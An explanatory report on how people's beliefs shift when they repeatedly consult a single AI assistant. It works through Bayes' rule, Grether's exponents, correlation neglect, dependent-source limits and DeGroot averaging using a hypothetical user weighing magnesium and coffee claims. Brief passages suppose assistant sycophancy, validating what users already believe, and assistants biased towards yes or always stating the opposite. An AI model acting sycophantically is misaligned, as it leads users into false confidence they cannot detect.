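# How people's beliefs change when they repeatedly consult one AI assistant

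## Consulting one assistant again and again, and the Bayesian standard

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many people now ask the same assistant question after question about their health, their work or the news, and seldom check its answers elsewhere. Their beliefs change as they do so. Probability theory describes how far each answer should change a belief. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to use experiments and usage records to study how far beliefs actually change, both after one answer and after ten or a hundred.

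By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, and more than 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, put Google's Gemini app at a billion users a month and Meta AI at more than a billion, though monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable. These figures don't measure how often each person asks questions or whether they check the answers.

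Ruth, a hypothetical user, sleeps badly. A colleague has told her that magnesium tablets help people fall asleep, and she has no strong view on it. She asks her assistant whether this is true and gets a qualified yes. A week later she asks about doses, and the assistant answers as if the tablets work. In the third week she mentions that she has had two good nights and asks again whether magnesium helps. In the fifth she asks whether to keep taking it. She never checks a medical website or asks a pharmacist. She now has four answers that support the claim, all from the same assistant, and how confident they should make her depends on what kind of source the assistant is.

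### What is fixed about the source, and what is not

A fixed source is one assistant that a user consults repeatedly and whose answers share the same errors. A company trains a language model on a very large body of text, adjusts it using feedback, and then serves the same model to everyone. If the text overstated the case for magnesium, or the feedback rewarded reassuring answers, the resulting bias is in the model's parameters and will affect the answer in week five much as it did in week one. It will also affect the answer Ruth's sister gets when she asks the same assistant from another city. Two users who compare their answers therefore get far less warning of a mistake than a patient whose two doctors disagree, because the same mistake can affect both users' answers.

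Other things do vary from one consultation to the next. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a "yes" one evening and a "perhaps" another. Asking several times averages out this randomness but does not reduce any error the draws share. Many assistants also store notes about a user, or process the earlier part of a conversation along with the new question. Once Ruth has mentioned her two good nights, later answers may depend on them, so she and her sister are no longer consulting quite the same source.

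Companies also replace the model itself. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for ChatGPT's free users. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* cites the company's internal tests, in which Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant. A user who has spent months working out how far to trust "ChatGPT" may have based her judgment on a model she no longer uses. The new model could well share some of the old one's errors and not others, and she can't tell which from the product's name.

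### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual standard for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how new evidence should alter a probability. Ruth's prior is the probability she gives the claim before she hears from the assistant, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The rule is easiest to handle in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: a probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

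posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the assistant answers yes to 60% of true health claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Ruth began at even odds, so her posterior odds are 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and her posterior probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The same answer would have raised a starting probability of 20% to 27%, and one of 90% to 93%.

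A fluent and confident yes should change her belief no more than a curt one, unless the assistant is fluent and confident more often about true claims than about false ones. An assistant that answered yes to every question would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its answers should not change her belief.

What Ruth already knows does affect the likelihood ratio. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (short for "data-generating process", the process that produces the answers). In the experiment they discuss, people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict on the same photograph and could revise their judgment. Because both had looked at the same photograph, the correct likelihood ratio compares how probable the AI's verdict is if the person pictured is over 21 with how probable it is if they are not, in both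 cases *given what the participant has already seen*. The same holds for magnesium. If Ruth's colleague got the idea from magazine articles that were also in the model's training text, the assistant's yes partly repeats what Ruth had already taken into account, so its likelihood ratio is lower than the 1.5 that the assistant's general record would suggest.

For the next answer, the posterior becomes the new prior. If a second yes were fresh evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 2.25 and Ruth's belief to 69%. Five such answers in all would raise her belief to 88%, and ten to 98%. But this calculation is valid only if the answers err independently of one another. Answers from a fixed source do not, so each further yes is weaker evidence than the one before.

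### Grether's rule and the standard departures from Bayes

People often depart from Bayes' rule, and a good deal of the research describes their departures with two exponents. The form goes back to the economist David Grether:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The exponent c measures how strongly a person uses the new evidence, and d how strongly she uses what she believed before. With c = d = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. A value of c below 1 is conservatism: the belief moves in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. A value above 1 is overreaction. A value of d below 1 is base-rate neglect, in which a person treats her prior as if it held less information than it does. Values of d above 1 are rare in experiments, and no standard name for them exists. Worked out for one answer with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the differences look like this:

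| c | d | Name | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bayes' rule | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Conservatism | 55% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | Overreaction | 69% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Base-rate neglect | 60% | 43% |

Base-rate neglect makes no difference when the prior is 50%, because the prior odds are then 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. This is why experimenters who want to isolate the response to new evidence often start people at 50%. The effect is large when the prior is 20%. A user who gives her initial doubt only half its proper weight ends up not far from even odds after one answer that weakly supports the claim.

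Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, was testing a claim by psychologists that people ignore base rates altogether. His results bore the psychologists out for participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, and were less clear for the rest. Kovach and colleagues have since fitted a version of the rule to AI advice and estimated c at 0.51 and d at 0.78, which is conservatism and base-rate neglect together. (Their version has a third term, for a slight general pull towards "over 21".)

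The exponents matter more when the consultations repeat. In logarithms the rule is a sum:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Each new answer therefore adds a fixed amount, while everything learnt earlier is multiplied by d. If c = 0.51 and d = 0.78, and Ruth hears a yes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 every week, her belief climbs from 50% to 55% after the first answer and eventually levels off at about 72%, where each answer adds only as much as she discounts. A user with c = d = 1 who treated the answers as independent would approach certainty. This is an extrapolation, because the estimates of c and d come from participants who judged a new face in every round. Still, it shows that conservatism and base-rate neglect might partly shield a user from a source that repeats itself, though the user would also learn too little from a good one.

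Two more departures from the Bayesian standard are correlation neglect and confirmation bias. Correlation neglect is treating answers that share a cause or an error as if they were independent evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people double-count correlated signals, so their beliefs respond too strongly when a story is retold. Confirmation bias, in the narrow sense that matters for updating, is giving more weight to evidence that agrees with one's present belief than to equally strong evidence against it, so that c is higher for welcome answers than for unwelcome ones. Ruth would show correlation neglect if she counted her four answers as four opinions, and confirmation bias if she remembered the yes in each and ignored the qualifications.

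### Two beliefs: the claim and the assistant

Suppose Ruth moves from 50% to 55% after an answer whose true likelihood ratio is 1.5. She may be conservative, with c at about 0.5. Or she may follow Bayes' rule exactly but underestimate the assistant's reliability, and so put the likelihood ratio at about 1.2. Her reported belief is the same either way. Kovach and colleagues make the same point about their own exponents, which fit both a person who misuses good information about the AI and a person who reasons correctly from a poor estimate of its reliability.

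A user has two separate beliefs, one about the claim and one about the assistant's reliability. Suppose the assistant is right with probability r, whether the true answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then r/(1 − r), which is 1.5 at r = 0.6 and 4 at r = 0.8. With a ratio of 4, a single yes takes a user from even odds to 80%. At r = 0.5, the answer gives no information about the claim. Ruth's opinion of the assistant therefore determines how far each answer moves her opinion of magnesium. Her opinion of magnesium can also change her opinion of the assistant. If she had been nearly certain that magnesium does nothing, a yes would have been a reason to think less of the assistant.

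When people can see whether the assistant was right, their belief about its reliability can be compared with a separate Bayesian standard. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a common one, the Beta–Binomial model, which represents a prior as a number of imagined past successes and failures. A user who starts as though she had already seen six right answers and four wrong ones puts the assistant's accuracy at 60%. Five right answers in a row raise her estimate to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If she starts as though she had seen 60 right and 40 wrong, the same five raise it only to 62%. Slow learning is therefore not in itself an error, since it may reflect long experience, and a researcher has to know how firm the prior was before calling the response conservative. The experiment's 240 participants used one simulated assistant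 for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and updated their beliefs about it at roughly half the Bayesian rate. They also carried their opinion of it from one task into the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks.

Ruth has no such score, because nobody marks her assistant's answers. Two good nights of sleep are weak evidence, since sleep also varies without tablets. She must therefore base her belief about its reliability on supplements on something else, perhaps its corrections to her grammar.

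A Bayesian user is correctly specified if her model of how the assistant picks its answers is true, even if she is unsure of the numbers in it. If the model is false, she is misspecified, and may reach false conclusions even when she applies Bayes' rule carefully. Kovach and colleagues point out that when a person does not know the process behind the answers, there is no unique Bayesian posterior until someone adds an assumption about how she thinks the process works. Any claim that a user of a real assistant "updated too much" therefore depends on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

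### What theory, experiment and records of use can establish

A theoretical model can show what a user will end up believing, assuming she applies a given rule, hears one source with a given pattern of errors, and never checks it. Whether Ruth fits those assumptions has to be established separately. The model can also show which assumption the result depends on, and this is often the most useful thing about it.

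To compare people's updating with the Bayesian standard, researchers need a setting where they know the right answer. Kovach and colleagues knew the age of everyone in their photographs and could count the AI's errors. The AI labeled about 83% of the people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were under. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.75, so an "over 21" verdict should move a participant from even odds to 73%. This figure holds only if the participant's errors and the AI's are independent given the true age of the person in the photograph. The researchers recorded each participant's belief before and after the verdict and paid for accuracy. Experimenters can also assign conditions at random and then attribute a difference between groups to the condition. Kovach and colleagues did this by telling half the participants how accurate the AI was. But these experiments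 are less like Ruth's situation. In Kovach and colleagues' study, the median session took 40 minutes and the AI could give only two responses. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's outputs in advance and let participants either accept an output or act on their own, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions or rephrase as they would in an ordinary conversation.

Conversation logs and case reports have those things, along with months of use and decisions that matter to the users. But they seldom contain a prior, and many of the questions in them have no settled answer. People who consult an assistant daily also differ from people who consult one twice a year, so a difference between their beliefs may predate their use of it. A log of Ruth's four conversations would show what she asked and what the assistant answered, but not whether she would have gone on taking the tablets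 anyway.

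## Theory: what an ideal Bayesian learns from one source she cannot check

An ideal Bayesian in Ruth's position would know that her assistant's answers share errors, and would allow for this. How much she could still learn depends on how large the shared part of the error is and how well she knows its size.

### How much ten answers from one source are worth

Suppose Ruth asks a question that has a number for an answer: by how many minutes does magnesium shorten the time people take to fall asleep? Each answer is the sum of three parts:

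answer = truth + lasting bias + fresh noise

The lasting bias is the error that all the answers share, and the fresh noise is the error that varies between answers. Before asking, Ruth's best guess is zero, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so she expects to be wrong by about two minutes.) She doesn't know the bias either, and thinks it is as likely to push the answers up as down. The bias and the noise each have a variance of 1. The true value, the bias and the noise are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

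When she averages n answers, the variance of the noise falls to 1/n, while that of the bias stays at 1. The average therefore misses the truth by an error with variance 1 + 1/n. To combine it with her prior she adds precisions, a precision being one divided by a variance:

1 / posterior variance = 1/4 + 1/(1 + 1/n)

After one answer, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the posterior variance is 1.33. After ten, it is 0.25 + 0.909 = 1.159, and the variance is 0.86. As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 1.25 and the variance falls toward a lower limit of 0.8. The first answer reduces the variance by 2.67 from its original value of 4, the next nine reduce it by 0.47, and all later answers combined could reduce it by only about 0.06 more.

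A user who shows correlation neglect correctly knows that each answer has a total error variance of 2, but she treats the ten answers as independent. She therefore adds ten precisions of 1/2 to her prior's 1/4, gets 5.25, and reports a variance of 0.19. Her estimate is 5/5.25, or 95%, of the average answer, when it should be 0.909/1.159, or 78%. If the ten answers average six minutes, she concludes 5.7 minutes instead of 4.7.

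Her true mean squared error follows from that weight. Discounting the truth by 4.8% contributes 0.048² × 4, or about 0.01. Taking on 95.2% of the error in the average contributes 0.952² × 1.1, or about 1.00. The total is about 1.01, more than five times what she reports.

| Answers from the one source | Correct posterior variance | Variance reported by a user who assumes independence | Her actual mean squared error |
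|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Her estimate is only slightly worse than the ideal one, but she greatly underestimates how wrong it might be. After ten answers, a range that she believes has a 95% chance of containing the truth contains it about 61% of the time, and after a hundred answers, about 22%. Because she is so confident, she sees little reason to look anything up.

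Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In Ruth's case, a single answer with an independent error would have a precision of 1/2. Her ten answers together have a precision of 0.909, so they are worth 1.8 independent answers, and an endless series from the same assistant would be worth exactly two. In general, the limit is one divided by the correlation between the errors of any two answers, and in Ruth's case that correlation is 1/2. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. The limit helps explain this, since an endless series would be worth ten independent answers at a correlation of 0.1 but hardly more than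 one at 0.9.

Ruth can't detect this correlation by asking again. She can estimate the fresh noise from the scatter among her ten answers, but the bias shifts all ten by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the scatter. One answer from a second assistant with an independent bias would add 0.5 to her precision and reduce the variance from 0.86 to 0.60, whereas no number of further questions to the first could reduce it below the floor of 0.8. If the second company trained its model on much the same text, the two biases overlap and the gain is smaller.

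### Judging the claim and the source together

So far Ruth has known how large her assistant's bias is likely to be. In practice she has to judge the assistant while using it to judge the claim. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, gives one of the standard models of this problem. It describes a source by two numbers: p, the probability that the source reports a claim if the claim is true, and q, the probability that it reports the claim if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of a report is p/q. A truth-teller has p = 1 and q = 0. A randomizer has p = q, so its reports carry no information. Partly reliable sources fall between the two. In another version of the model, the source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer. The listener doesn't know which, so she uses the same report to revise her beliefs about both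 the claim and the source.

The two numbers can also describe a source that is biased towards yes. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) includes a source that endorses an option 90% of the time when it is the better one and 50% of the time when it is the worse. An endorsement from this source has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in the option's favour, while a refusal to endorse has a ratio of 5 against it. If Ruth's assistant had this bias, she would learn more from a no than from a yes.

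Suppose, then, that Ruth is already 80% sure of another claim, that afternoon coffee delays her sleep. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or pure noise, which says yes or no at random. If the assistant is good, it says yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is noise, it says yes with probability 0.5. Since she began by giving the two possibilities equal weight, her belief that the assistant is good becomes:

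- after a yes, 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%
- after a no, 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%

Her belief about coffee also changes. The assistant is right 70% of the time, averaged over the two possibilities, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and raises her belief from 80% to 90%, while a no lowers it to 63%.

Nobody checked the claim about coffee, so Ruth's trust in the assistant rose or fell only according to whether its answer matched what she already believed. If she had started at 50%, a good source and a random one would each have said yes half the time, so the answer would not have changed her trust. Her sister also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she starts out 80% sure that coffee makes no difference. The same yes lowers her trust in the assistant to 34%, even though it raises her belief in the claim from 20% to 37%.

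The effect builds up over many claims. If Ruth asks about ten separate matters, is 80% sure of each, and gets ten answers that agree with her, the odds that the assistant is good multiply by 0.74/0.50 each time and reach about 50 to 1. This reasoning is sound as long as she is right about 80% of the claims she is 80% sure of. If she is right about only half of them, a source that is 90% accurate will agree with her half the time and look to her like noise, but she would become 98% sure that an assistant that agreed with everything was good. Simulations of sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to validate what the user has said, rely on this gap between confidence and accuracy.

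Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, distinguish two ways of estimating how good a source is. Outcome-based updating compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true. Expectation-based updating, the only kind available to Ruth, compares them with what one currently believes. In their simulations, an agent received ten reports from one source and revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each. When this agent began at even odds on the claim, it ended up hardly more accurate than an agent that kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds. Both agents did poorly when the source was wrong more often than right, because they began with some trust in it and took its consistency as a sign of quality. In some conditions a wrong estimate of the source still led to accurate beliefs, and in others no strategy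 helped. Ruth may therefore gain very little by revising her trust after each unchecked answer instead of picking a sensible level and keeping to it.

Once Ruth has heard an answer, her beliefs about the claim and about the source depend on each other. For example, if coffee turns out to be harmless, an assistant that said yes is probably noise. A full Bayesian tracks this by storing a probability for each combination of the two. An ordinary person is more likely to remember two separate numbers, 90% for the claim and 60% for the assistant. If Ruth asks about coffee again, and the assistant's errors are independent each time, a second yes should raise her belief in the claim to 94%. With two separate numbers she gets 96%, because the first yes counts once as evidence about coffee and again through the extra trust it gave her in the assistant. Keeping only two numbers also makes the order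 of the answers matter. A yes and a no should cancel and leave her at 80%, but she ends at 77% if the yes comes first and at 75% if the no does.

### Why more answers may never settle the question

Even an endless series of answers may not reveal both the truth and the quality of the source. *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2010) describes a Bayesian who sees an endless series of signals about a claim that is either true or false. If she knows how often the signals are right, and that rate is more than half, she learns the truth with certainty, and so does anyone else who sees the same signals, whatever each believed at the start. If she is unsure how often they are right and gives some probability to every rate from 0 to 100%, she never becomes certain, however many signals she sees.

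Suppose Ruth asks the magnesium question a thousand times and gets a yes 70% of the time. This could mean either that magnesium works and the assistant is right about it 70% of the time, or that magnesium does nothing and the assistant is right about it only 30% of the time. Another thousand answers would give her a more precise estimate of how often it says yes, but wouldn't help her decide between the two explanations. She can only compare them by how plausible she found each accuracy rate before she began. If she thought each rate probable in proportion to its size, 70% is 7/3 times as probable as 30%, and her belief that magnesium works rises from 50% to 70% and stays there. For the same reason, the lasting bias in the earlier example kept her variance from falling below a certain level.

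Two users can therefore hear the same endless series of signals and still disagree. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also describe conditions under which they end up further apart than they began, because they make different assumptions about the source. The listener in the first case became certain because she assigned zero probability to the source being wrong more often than right. Someone who consults an AI system about an obscure supplement could reasonably decline to rule that out.

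### Using one's own judgment as the yardstick

People can check an assistant's answers against their own experience and reasoning. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model what happens when these are slightly biased. In their model, which is about news, a person faces a long series of separate issues, such as whether masks stop infection or how much fraud there was in an election. On each issue she has her own conclusion and a report from a source, but she never sees the truth. The model defines the accuracy of a source, or of her own reasoning, as its correlation with the truth, and its bias as its correlation with what one political side would like the truth to be. She may know that her own reasoning is not very accurate, but she is certain that it is unbiased.

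Over many issues she learns how closely the source's reports track her own conclusions. That correlation has two parts:

observed correlation = own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

Because she believes her own bias to be zero, she puts the whole correlation down to the first part and divides by her own accuracy to find the source's. Her trust in the source therefore settles at:

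trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Suppose a person's own accuracy is 0.2 and her bias is 0.1. She trusts an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6, as she should. A second source has an accuracy of only 0.3 but a bias of 0.7 in her own direction, and she trusts it at 0.3 + 0.07/0.2 = 0.65, so she prefers the worse source. A third source, as accurate as the second and equally biased in the opposite direction, gets −0.05, and she considers it worthless. If her own accuracy were 0.8 and her bias were the same, she would trust the second source at 0.39, well below the 0.6 she would give the unbiased one. The amplification is therefore strongest on subjects she knows little about, and many people consult an assistant on such subjects.

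In the same model, an unbiased person learns the true accuracy of each source in the long run, no matter how noisy her reasoning is, because the noise averages out over many issues. If she has no reasoning of her own to compare with a source's claims, she learns nothing about its accuracy, because everything she has seen is compatible with the source being anywhere from always right to always wrong. Schulz and colleagues likewise hold that people need some feedback or outside knowledge to judge a source, and the people in their experiment struggled to notice a source's slant when feedback was noisy.

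The model also implies that asking a second assistant is only a partial remedy. Gentzkow and colleagues found that people who consult sources on all sides can disagree as much as people who each consult one, because they judge every source by their own biased standard. A second assistant reduces the error from the first one's bias but not the error from the user's own.

Much of the result depends on assuming that the person has seen an unlimited number of issues and is almost certain of her own neutrality. The second assumption can be loosened a little, since the main results still hold if she allows for a small bias of her own. Whether users judge assistants on health or work the way the model's readers judge the news is an empirical question. A user who favors natural remedies and consults an assistant trained on text with the same bias would fit the model reasonably well.

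### Why a correctly specified user cannot expect her belief to drift

Although trust can go wrong in many ways, a property of Bayes' rule limits how far a fixed source can lead an ideal Bayesian. A user whose model is correctly specified can expect the next answer to change her belief, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower that belief on average. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. The proof of the limit takes four steps.

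1. Her belief after a yes is the probability that the claim is true *and* the answer is yes, divided by the probability of a yes.
2. She hears a yes with exactly the probability by which step 1 divides. Multiplying the belief by its chance of occurring therefore leaves the probability that the claim is true and the answer is yes.
3. The same holds for a no.
4. The average of her possible future beliefs is the sum of these two products. The assistant must say one or the other, so the sum is simply the probability that the claim is true, which is her belief now.

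In the coffee example, Ruth had a 62% chance of hearing a yes, which would raise her belief to 90.3%, and a 38% chance of hearing a no, which would lower it to 63.2%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 80%, where she began. Repeating this step shows that her expected belief stays at 80% over any number of answers. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar say implies that "the expectation of future beliefs" given the available information equals current beliefs. The proof requires only that her model of how the assistant picks its answers is true, so it holds even if the answers aren't independent or the source is dishonest.

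The average covers every kind of source she thinks she may have. If her assistant is in fact noise, her belief about coffee will fall from 80% to 77% on average, and if the assistant is good, her belief will rise to 83%. Only an even mixture of the two gives 80%. A million people who consult one assistant all have the same source, so their beliefs about a single claim may well all drift the same way even if each of them reasons perfectly. Drift in one direction across many claims and many unrelated assistants would be harder to reconcile with correctly specified users.

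### The 1-in-99 ceiling, and how a false model removes it

The same reasoning gives a limit on how often an ideal Bayesian can end up convinced of something false. If Ruth starts at even odds on a claim, how likely is she to ever become 99% sure of it even though it is false?

If the claim is false, she has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure that it is true. The proof uses all the series of answers that would bring her to 99% for the first time. After any one of them, she holds the claim to be at least 99 times as likely true as false. Because her model is correct, these series do occur at least 99 times as often with a true claim as with a false one. The claim is true with probability 1/2, so the series that occur with a true claim have a total probability of at most 1/2, and those that occur with a false claim have at most 1/2 × 1/99. Dividing the second figure by 1/2, the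 probability that the claim is false, gives the bound of 1 in 99. The same argument shows that if the claim is true, she has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure that it is false.

The maximum chance that she becomes confident in a falsehood does not depend on how many questions she asks, but it rises with her prior odds. A user who begins 80% sure of a falsehood (odds of 4 to 1) has at most a 4 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it.

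Like the martingale property, the ceiling holds on average over her prior on the source. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 99.5% chance that her assistant always tells the truth and a 0.5% chance that it always states the opposite. A single answer then makes her 99.5% sure. If her assistant is the liar, she is certain to become convinced of a falsehood. The ceiling still holds because, if her prior is correct, the chance that she has the liar is only one in two hundred. It does not apply to the users of one particular bad assistant considered on their own.

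Acemoglu and Ozdaglar reach the related conclusion that misinformation has limited room to spread among people who reason by Bayes' rule from a correct model. Such people choose whichever option they think is more likely to be right, so they cannot be wrong more often than they are right. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar therefore use non-Bayesian models to study how misinformation spreads.

The step "because her model is true" fails when the user's model is misspecified. She may be 99% sure of a claim after a certain series of answers, but that series may not accompany true claims 99 times as often as false ones. Under her own model she still expects no drift, but the model's probabilities no longer match actual frequencies.

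Correlation neglect, which here means treating repeated answers as independent evidence, is enough to make a user nearly certain of a falsehood. Suppose the assistant is right about 60% of claims like Ruth's and repeats its first answer whenever she asks again. A correctly specified user who hears a yes goes from 50% to 60% and stays there, however often she asks. A user who neglects the correlation multiplies her odds by 1.5 with each yes and passes 99% at the twelfth. If the claim is false, the assistant's first answer is yes with probability 40%, so this user has a 40% chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood if she keeps asking. For a correctly specified user, that chance is at most about 1%. The user in the model of Gentzkow and colleagues has a similar problem because she wrongly assumes that she has no bias of her own, so she cannot discover it from more evidence.

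A user can avoid much of this without knowing how her assistant works, as long as she gives some probability to the way it actually works. If she is 95% sure that the answers are independent and gives a 5% probability to the assistant repeating its first answer, her belief in the claim rises to about 78% by the fifth yes, then falls to 62% by the twelfth. It falls because twelve yeses in a row are far more probable from an assistant that repeats its first answer than from one that is right 60% of the time and makes errors independently from one question to the next.

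## Theory: users who average their belief with the assistant's

A Bayesian has to keep track of what she has already heard and work out how much of the next answer repeats it. Many people may do something simpler and move part of the way towards an opinion that differs from their own. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave this habit its standard mathematical form in a 1974 paper on how a group might reach agreement. Economists and engineers have since used his model to study how opinions spread.

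### The DeGroot rule for one user and one assistant

Under the DeGroot rule, each member of a group holds a numerical opinion and gives a fixed weight to every member, including herself. Her weights add up to 1. In each round, she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before. *Trust and manipulation in social networks* (Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2013) interprets the weight she gives another person as her trust in that person, and the weight she gives herself as confidence in her own opinion.

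Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that afternoon coffee delays sleep, and her sister Anna thinks there is a 20% chance. If each gives the other's belief a weight of 0.1, they move to 74% and 26% after one conversation, and after many they agree on 50%. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes this long-run consensus as a key prediction of this averaging rule.

Now suppose that Anna talks to an assistant instead, and that it also puts the probability at 80%. Nothing she believes changes the assistant's view, so in the terms of the model it gives all its weight to itself. (An assistant that its makers retrain on users' beliefs would behave differently.) Write p(t) for Anna's belief after t consultations, a for the assistant's view, and β for her reliance weight, the share of her new belief that she takes from the assistant each time. Then:

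p(t+1) = (1 − β) p(t) + βa

Each consultation closes a share β of the gap between her belief and the assistant's. After t consultations, a share (1 − β)^t of the original gap remains:

p(t) = a − (1 − β)^t × (a − p(0))

Anna's belief starts at 0.2 and the assistant's is 0.8, so the gap is 0.6. With β = 0.1, her belief passes 0.5 at the seventh consultation. After ten consultations, about 35% of the gap remains and her belief is 0.59. After twenty, 12% remains and her belief is 0.73.

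The reliance weight determines how fast the user's belief moves, but not where it ends up. A more cautious user with β = 0.02 needs fifty consultations to reach 58%, but her belief still converges to 80%. Both users approach 80% whether or not the assistant is right. For someone who asks about coffee three times a year, the speed matters more than the final belief. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar caution that the "long run" in models of this kind may be longer than a person's life.

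### Returning to one's own reasons, or to a second source

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that people never entirely let go of the opinion they started with. In their model, which Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, set out alongside DeGroot's, each round also pulls a person back towards her initial view. For Anna this adds one term, with a weight γ:

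p(t+1) = (1 − β − γ) p(t) + βa + γp(0)

Her belief stops moving when p(t+1) equals p(t), which happens at (βa + γp(0)) / (β + γ). With γ = 0.05, this is (0.08 + 0.01) / 0.15, or 0.6.

Anna would fit this model if, each time she asked about coffee, she also recalled why she had doubted the claim, perhaps because she drank coffee at five o'clock for years and slept well. The limit of her belief depends on the ratio of the two weights. If she asks the assistant twice as often but recalls her own reasons no more often than before, β in effect doubles to 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.68. In the plain DeGroot model, asking more often only brings her to the assistant's view sooner, but here it also leaves her permanently closer to that view. The pull towards the starting opinion is useful only if that opinion had some basis, since a user who began by believing a false rumour would never fully give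 it up.

Suppose Anna returns to the plain rule but also asks a pharmacist, who always puts the probability at 20%, and gives the pharmacist a weight of 0.1 as well. Her belief now settles at 50%, halfway between the assistant's estimate and the pharmacist's. Her starting opinion no longer matters, so she would end there even if she had begun at 90%.

This result assumes that she asks the pharmacist as often as the assistant. If she sees the pharmacist once for every ten consultations with the assistant, her belief eventually swings between about 71% just after each visit and 77% just before the next. The result also requires the second source to disagree substantially with the first. If she replaces the pharmacist with another AI assistant that gives a probability of 70%, perhaps because its makers trained it on similar text, her belief settles at 75%.

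| Consultations | Assistant only | With a pull to her starting opinion | With a second source at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 20 | 73% | 58% | 50% |
| Limit | 80% | 60% | 50% |

After one consultation, Anna's belief is 26% in all three cases, so an experiment that measures the effect of a single answer cannot show which of these models a person follows. After twenty consultations, the models' predictions differ by 23 percentage points.

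### Why mere repetition moves an averaging user

Suppose the assistant started from even odds on coffee and reached 80% because it had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that this evidence is independent of Anna's, and that the assistant repeats the same view whenever she asks. Anna's prior odds are 1 to 4. If she is a correctly specified Bayesian, she multiplies them by 4 after the first answer, reaches 50%, and stays there however often she asks again. If she averages with β = 0.1, she is at only 26% after the first answer, passes 50% at the seventh, and approaches 80% as she keeps asking. Averaging therefore makes her give the assistant's evidence too little weight at first, and eventually her own evidence has almost no effect on her belief.

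An averaging user who knows that the assistant will repeat itself can also work out in advance that her belief will be at 59% after ten consultations, whereas a correctly specified Bayesian cannot expect her belief to drift in a particular direction.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term persuasion bias for people's failure to account for possible repetition in the information they receive. In a working-paper version, they say that repeated exposure to an opinion has a cumulative effect on a person's belief. Persuasion bias is a form of correlation neglect, and it explains why someone trying to reason well might still average their belief with the assistant's. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, note that theorists have justified the DeGroot rule as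 naively repeating a step that is correct the first time.

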